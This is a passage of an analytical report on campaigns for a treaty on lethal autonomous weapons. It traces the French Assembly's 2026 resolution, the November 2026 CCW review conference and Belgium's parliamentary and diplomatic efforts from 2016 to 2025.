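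France had meanwhile moved closer to supporting a treaty. In 2018 it had proposed a declaration instead. In June 2026 Le Grip said that her group supported the CCW's work towards a legally binding instrument, and Pribetich listed France with Belgium, Austria, Germany and Spain among the EU members that had backed the idea of one. The debate in Paris was by then mostly about where to negotiate. The campaign may have contributed to this shift, but so may the ethics committee, the progress of the Geneva talks and the growing number of other governments in favour, and there is no evidence of how much each mattered.

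### The resolution of June 2026

Pribetich and several colleagues introduced a resolution on 5 May 2026, six months before the CCW's review conference. The European affairs committee amended and adopted it on 17 June. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de résolution européenne en faveur d'un traité juridiquement contraignant* (2026) invites the French government and the other CCW parties to promote the opening of negotiations within the convention at the November conference, based on the experts' draft of 12 May 2025. It also calls for an international conference where like-minded states would declare a common intention to start negotiations, and for a public clarification of the French position on autonomy in lethal weapons.

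The deputies wanted to use the CCW while preparing an alternative to it. Pribetich told the committee that he did not intend to abandon the convention, but that after thirteen years of discussion without the necessary unanimity, it was time for a "coalition of the willing". This partly meets the request that Patrouillard and his co-signatories had made.

Le Grip proposed deleting the second track, the conference, which she called an unidentified diplomatic and legal object, but the committee refused. It also rejected her proposal to rewrite another paragraph to mention only work in the CCW and remove support for the "numerous voices" from civil society. Her proposals to replace "effective" human control with "appropriate" control and to protect freedom of research also failed.

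She won on other points. The committee deleted a paragraph urging the European institutions to take up the need for negotiations, and Pribetich's milder substitute, a request for a common position from the EU's Council, lapsed as a result. The resolution's title still refers to a common European position. According to the record of the debate, the committee also deleted the request that the government put the subject on the EU's agenda, but the request remains in the published text.

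Le Grip's most important success was an amendment, supported by Pribetich, stating that the definition of a lethal autonomous weapons system does not cover SALIA. Le Grip explained that the original wording might have included missile defences and targeting aids already in service. But if France rejects SALA outright and the definition leaves out SALIA, a treaty of "prohibitions and regulations" seems to have little left to regulate. The amendment brought the resolution into line with French doctrine and took it further from the coalition's proposal, which calls for rules on the weapons that remain legal.

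The list of those Pribetich consulted in his hearings includes the Red Cross, two ministries and the arms company Thales, but not HI or the coalition. The resolution mentions repeated appeals by non-governmental organisations, but only in general terms. Any influence HI had on it was therefore probably indirect, through years of joint campaigning.

It is unclear what happened to the text after June. Vie publique still described it as a proposed resolution on 20 November, although the Assembly's rules allow a committee's text to become final without a vote of the whole house. Such a resolution expresses the deputies' opinion and does not bind the government.

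### The review conference of November 2026

Ifri's *« Robots tueurs »* (2026), an editorial from the French Institute of International Relations, called the conference a moment of truth for the CCW, whose members had to decide whether to open negotiations. It began in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia held up the first day by disputing the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots coalition counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

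Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a clear majority of states failed to win support for negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. By Thursday evening, the proposal's main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. During the last night, the majority gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still contained a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and they were removed by half past three. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

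Russia rejected the decisive word, but the United States had helped to weaken the text. Its delegation argued that a binding treaty would give an advantage to adversaries who ignored it, as the trade site Developpez reported in *Les USA vont s'opposer à l'adoption d'un traité international juridiquement contraignant* (2026). The French ministry had made a similar argument in 2019, but concluded that states should keep talking until the major powers could agree, whereas the Americans opposed binding rules altogether.

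Reporters disagreed about how bad the result was. Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026), a Swiss agency report, presented it as the foundation of a framework that states would draw up over two years. Loupia emphasised that autonomous weapons would escape international rules for at least two more years. Loupia's reading is more convincing, because although the text due by 2028 could in principle still become a binding protocol, that would require consensus again, and neither Russia nor the United States has given any sign of changing its mind.

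France's conduct is harder to establish. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* report, lists seven countries that led the push for a treaty within one year, including Belgium but not France. France may still have supported the slower proposal for 2028, which would fit the position Le Grip described in June. Much of the final bargaining took place in private, and Løvold's account mentions no French intervention on either side.

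The coalition's executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk", since armies are already using the technology. No separate reaction from HI is known. The outcome supports the prediction Fortin and colleagues made almost three years earlier that the CCW would not produce a treaty. But the French government's objection also still stands, because Russia and the United States would presumably stay out of a treaty written outside the CCW. France can now wait for the 2028 text, which both countries can veto, or help convene the conference of like-minded states that the deputies asked for in June.

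## Campaigning in Belgium

Belgian campaigners knew a method that had worked twice, in which parliament bans a weapon in national law and the government then argues for a treaty. According to Human Rights Watch (2018), Belgium was the first country to ban anti-personnel mines and the first to ban cluster munitions. Defossé (2021), in *Proposition de résolution relative à un traité international interdisant les systèmes d'armes*, dates the two laws to 1996 and 2006, a year or two before the corresponding treaties.

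A national ban needs only one parliamentary majority, and it commits the country's diplomats and gives other states a definition to copy. Defossé, a Green deputy, believes that the Belgian laws gave momentum to the treaties. This is plausible, but the effect of the laws alone is hard to measure because Belgium was also active in both sets of negotiations.

It is unclear how much HI Belgium helped win the two laws. It set up the Ban Advocates only after Belgium had banned cluster munitions. The earlier campaigns and this one also have a person in common. GRIP (2022) announced a webinar on autonomous weapons with Stan Brabant as a speaker. He had worked for HI for many years and led its research and advocacy on weapons.

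Belgium's list of prohibited arms is in the law of 8 June 2006 on economic and individual activities with weapons. Article 2 defines terms, and the first paragraph of article 3 lists what is prohibited, including mines and cluster munitions. To ban another weapon, parliament only has to add a definition to article 2 and an entry to article 3.

### The resolution of July 2018

Two Green deputies, Hellings and De Vriendt, proposed a ban on research into fully autonomous weapons and on their production, trade and use in *Proposition de résolution relative à l'interdiction de la recherche, la production* (2016). The defence committee of the Chamber of Representatives, the lower house, held a hearing on 6 December 2017. A few hours before what was probably this hearing, 88 Belgian researchers in robotics and AI asked the federal government for a national ban (The Brussels Times, *Scientists call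 for prohibition of “killer robots” in open letter*). They shared the coalition's worries about easier wars and unclear responsibility, and also feared an arms race.

The governing parties preferred a weaker text. On 4 July 2018 the committee voted 9–2 to work from a new proposal by Peter Buysrogge of the N-VA, the Flemish nationalist party. *Proposition de résolution visant à interdire l'utilisation, par la Défense belge* (Vandenput and Thiery, 2018) records the argument that followed. Buysrogge considered the ban on research and development the weak point of the Green text. Hellings objected that the new text banned only use, and only by the army in military operations, so the police could still use such weapons and companies could still make them. Hendrik Bogaert, a Flemish Christian democrat, answered that "ban" also covered production and military research. Alain Top, a socialist, asked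 why, in that case, the text did not mention them.

Top was right that the requests in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Résolution visant à interdire l'utilisation, par la Défense belge, de robots tueurs* (2018), adopted on 19 July, do not mention production or military research. The deputies asked the government to ensure that the army would never deploy "killer robots" in military operations. They also asked its diplomats to work on an international definition, particularly in the CCW, and to join like-minded countries in seeking a worldwide ban on the use of fully automated killer robots and armed drones. They wanted support for civilian robotics as well. The title also covers the army's use of armed drones, but the request about the army does not mention them.

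Like the French resolution of 2026, this resolution did not change the law. Miller's *Voorstel van resolutie over een actieve bijdrage van België* proposed going further by banning the financing, possession and use of autonomous weapons in Belgium. Before the 2019 election, the defence committee also rejected a bill to add autonomous weapons to the 2006 law. Belgium thus had a policy against these weapons, but not the legal ban that had come first with mines and cluster munitions.

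### The appeal of May 2021

The next government promised in its coalition agreement of 30 September 2020 that Belgium would take the initiative on rules for fully autonomous weapons, with a view to an international ban. On 15 April 2021 Belgium became chair of the CCW's group of experts.

HI Belgium and fourteen other organisations, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and GRIP, responded with the article in Le Soir on 4 May. GRIP's copy, *Interdire les robots tueurs avant qu'il soit trop tard* (2021), makes the coalition's usual arguments about civilians and responsibility. It also warns of accidents as war becomes faster, and of governments turning the weapons on their own people. It cites a poll in which 66% of Belgians opposed the use of killer robots.

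The signatories, including HI Belgium, asked the foreign minister to accept nothing less than a CCW mandate to negotiate the treaty the coalition wanted. They argued that Belgium should lead because it had banned mines and cluster munitions early. They did not ask for a new national ban, although a bill for one was before the Chamber, so their appeal addressed only the second stage of the Belgian method.

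The article's one visible effect was on a proposal for a treaty resolution by Defossé and nine other Greens, dated 10 May, six days later. The preamble cites the appeal and lists HI Belgium among the signatories, which is the clearest trace of HI in the Belgian parliamentary papers on autonomous weapons. But the deputies also cited a Human Rights Watch report, an opinion poll and the coalition agreement, and might well have made the proposal without the appeal.

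The diplomatic request failed when the CCW's review conference of December 2021 adopted no negotiating mandate. *Encadrement des robots tueurs*, a GRIP paper (Bannenberg, 2022), called this a missed opportunity. Although Belgium could chair the experts' discussions, it had no way to overcome a veto.

### The hearing of November 2021

On 10 November 2021 the defence committee held a hearing on the Greens' resolution and on a bill by Kris Verduyckt of Vooruit, the Flemish socialist party, that would add autonomous weapons to the 2006 law.

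Minor spoke for Article 36, a British organisation that helped to coordinate the coalition. In *Leadership at the Belgian parliament on regulating autonomous weapons* (2021), she names the Belgian Red Cross, the peace organisation PAX and the Belgian defence ministry among the other speakers, but not HI. The Belgian Red Cross wanted binding international rules without delay because the technology was developing so fast (Croix-Rouge de Belgique, 2021).

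The Red Cross speakers said a fixed target profile is not enough because a house becomes a military target if soldiers operate from it and may become civilian again when they leave. Someone therefore has to check the target again between the decision to attack and the attack. The speakers doubted that anyone could program a machine to make such judgements in changing surroundings.

Minor urged the deputies to bring the bill closer to the coalition's proposal by adding a separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people. She also advised against relying on the difference between "offensive" and "defensive" weapons, since what matters is how a system works and how far people control it. The deputies later spent much of their debate on that difference.

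### How the deputies amended the treaty resolution

The defence minister sent the committee written advice on the resolution on 17 October 2022. The amendments of March 2023 probably broadly reflect the ministry's objections. Defossé, Lacroix and colleagues (2023), in *Proposition de résolution relative à un traité international interdisant les systèmes d'armes*, deleted the original demand for a national ban on research, development and use. They noted instead that the army had no fully autonomous lethal weapons and no plans to use them, that it already had a commission to review the legality of new weapons, and that the government's STAR defence plan excluded systems able to use lethal force against people without real human control. They added that, according to experts, semi-autonomous systems would be decisive in future combat.

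These additions suggest that the ministry was willing to renounce the weapons as policy but did not want a law to restrict its research. The deleted demand mattered because a later government can change a defence plan much more easily than a law.

On the treaty, the deputies still followed the precedent of mines and cluster munitions, but more cautiously. Under the 2021 text, the government was to negotiate with like-minded countries if the CCW could not agree. Under the new one, Belgium would keep working in the CCW and, if the deadlock persisted, take parallel steps with a "significant number" of such countries. In return, five parties signed the amendments instead of one. In April 2024 the MR, the French-speaking liberals, signed an amendment recalling Belgium's support for the General Assembly's first resolution (Defossé, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024, *Proposition de résolution relative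 à un traité international interdisant les systèmes d'armes*).

The N-VA still wanted more exceptions. On 2 May 2024, Francken, Buysrogge and Safai proposed replacing the request for a ban with one for an international regulatory framework (*Proposition de résolution relative à un traité international interdisant les systèmes d'armes*, 2024). They wanted to allow autonomous weapons against threats too fast for human reactions, against clear military targets such as tanks, and in places with few or no civilians, such as under water or in space. No vote on the resolution is known, and a general election followed in June.

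### The bill to change the 2006 law

Verduyckt's bill got a little further, and the committee approved it in first reading on 17 April 2024 after three years of intermittent discussion. *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 8 juin 2006* (Ponthier, 2024) records votes of 9–4 for both the new definition and the new entry in the list of prohibited arms.

The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 8 juin 2006* (2024) defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that can both select and attack a person, or a target with a person in it, without human control. A drone that hunted for crewed tanks by itself would be illegal, but a system that shot down incoming missiles would remain legal because missiles have no crew.

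Two weaknesses remained. Verduyckt had described *meaningful* human control as crucial, but the adopted definition says only "human control", so an army could argue that switching a weapon on was enough control. The committee also did not add the separate ban Minor had recommended, so a weapon that targeted people under some human control would have stayed legal.

Verduyckt insisted that the bill concerned only offensive weapons. Buysrogge replied that offensive and defensive weapons are often hard to tell apart, and that the bill could hamper automatic air defence. He had a point, since the definition makes no exception for defence and an anti-aircraft system may have to fire at a plane with a pilot in it.

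The bill had to go through a second reading because Darya Safai of the N-VA requested one. *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 8 juin 2006* (Francken, Buysrogge and Safai, 2024) then proposed to ban only those autonomous weapons that could not respect distinction and proportionality, two basic rules of the laws of war. Such a ban would have added little, because using those weapons is already illegal. A more substantial companion amendment would have required autonomous weapons to have means of verifying that they complied with the law, and a clear chain of responsibility from design to use. No second vote is known to have taken place before the election.

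### The rejection of March 2025

Staf Aerts, a Green deputy, reintroduced the bill in the new parliament, where the war in Ukraine now dominated the debate. Ponthier (2025), in *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 8 juin 2006*, reports that Theo Francken said Ukraine needed such weapons to win the war and that Russia was using them without restraint. Francken called a total ban on research and development unrealistic and said the Belgian manufacturer FN Herstal was fully involved in the field. He became defence minister in February 2025, before the final vote.

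Annick Ponthier of the far-right Vlaams Belang, who wrote the committee's report, opposed the bill. She argued that AI could be more accurate than soldiers and that whoever set a weapon's parameters would be responsible for its actions. Nawal Farih, a Flemish Christian democrat, opposed machines that kill people without human intervention, but said a Belgian ban would not stop other countries and could leave Belgium weaker. She wanted a worldwide ban instead.

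Aerts asked whether Belgium would also abandon its principles if Russia used chemical weapons. The comparison is fair as a moral challenge, but it does not address Farih's worry about acting alone, because nearly every state has joined the treaty against chemical weapons. Aerts also quoted the chief of defence, who had written that "in that sense" he favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The phrase "in that sense" suggests that his support depended on how the law defined such weapons.

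The committee had asked the Council of State, the chief of defence, the International Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and Ifri for written advice, but not HI Belgium. On 26 March 2025 the committee rejected the bill by 12 votes to 4. Aerts repeatedly asked the governing parties to explain their votes, but none did. The report does not record how each member voted, but the balance of seats suggests that Vooruit, whose deputy had written the original bill, also voted against it.

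### Belgium at the United Nations

The government nevertheless continued to support international rules. On 14 October 2025, Belgium and 20 other states submitted the draft of the UN General Assembly's *Systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* (2025). Belgium was the only NATO member among them. The draft became the Assembly's third resolution on these weapons and put the subject on the agenda for the following year.

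Two months later, a member of the Belgian negotiating team described the country's position in a military journal. In *Les armes autonomes et les défis de leur régulation*, Naessens (2025), a lieutenant-colonel and Belgium's military attaché in Geneva, wrote that Belgium insists on meaningful human control and holds commanders responsible for the weapons they use. At the experts' latest meeting, Belgium had again raised the danger that armed groups might acquire autonomous weapons.

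He also expected military benefits, including faster reactions, less risk to soldiers and, in some conditions, fewer civilian casualties. Belgium does not develop autonomous weapons independently, and he suggested that it join projects with other countries, preferably European ones. HI Belgium and its partners would be very unlikely to recommend this, but it is compatible with the treaty they want.

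Naessens wrote that Belgium remained active in the CCW but did not rule out another process that might lead to a ban or regulation with broad international support. This position is close to the amended resolution of 2023. Belgium's reported part in the push for a quick treaty in November 2026 is consistent with the committee's vote against a national ban, because a government may accept limits that also bind others but refuse to adopt them alone. Without a national ban, however, Belgium can no longer lead by example as it did with mines and cluster munitions.
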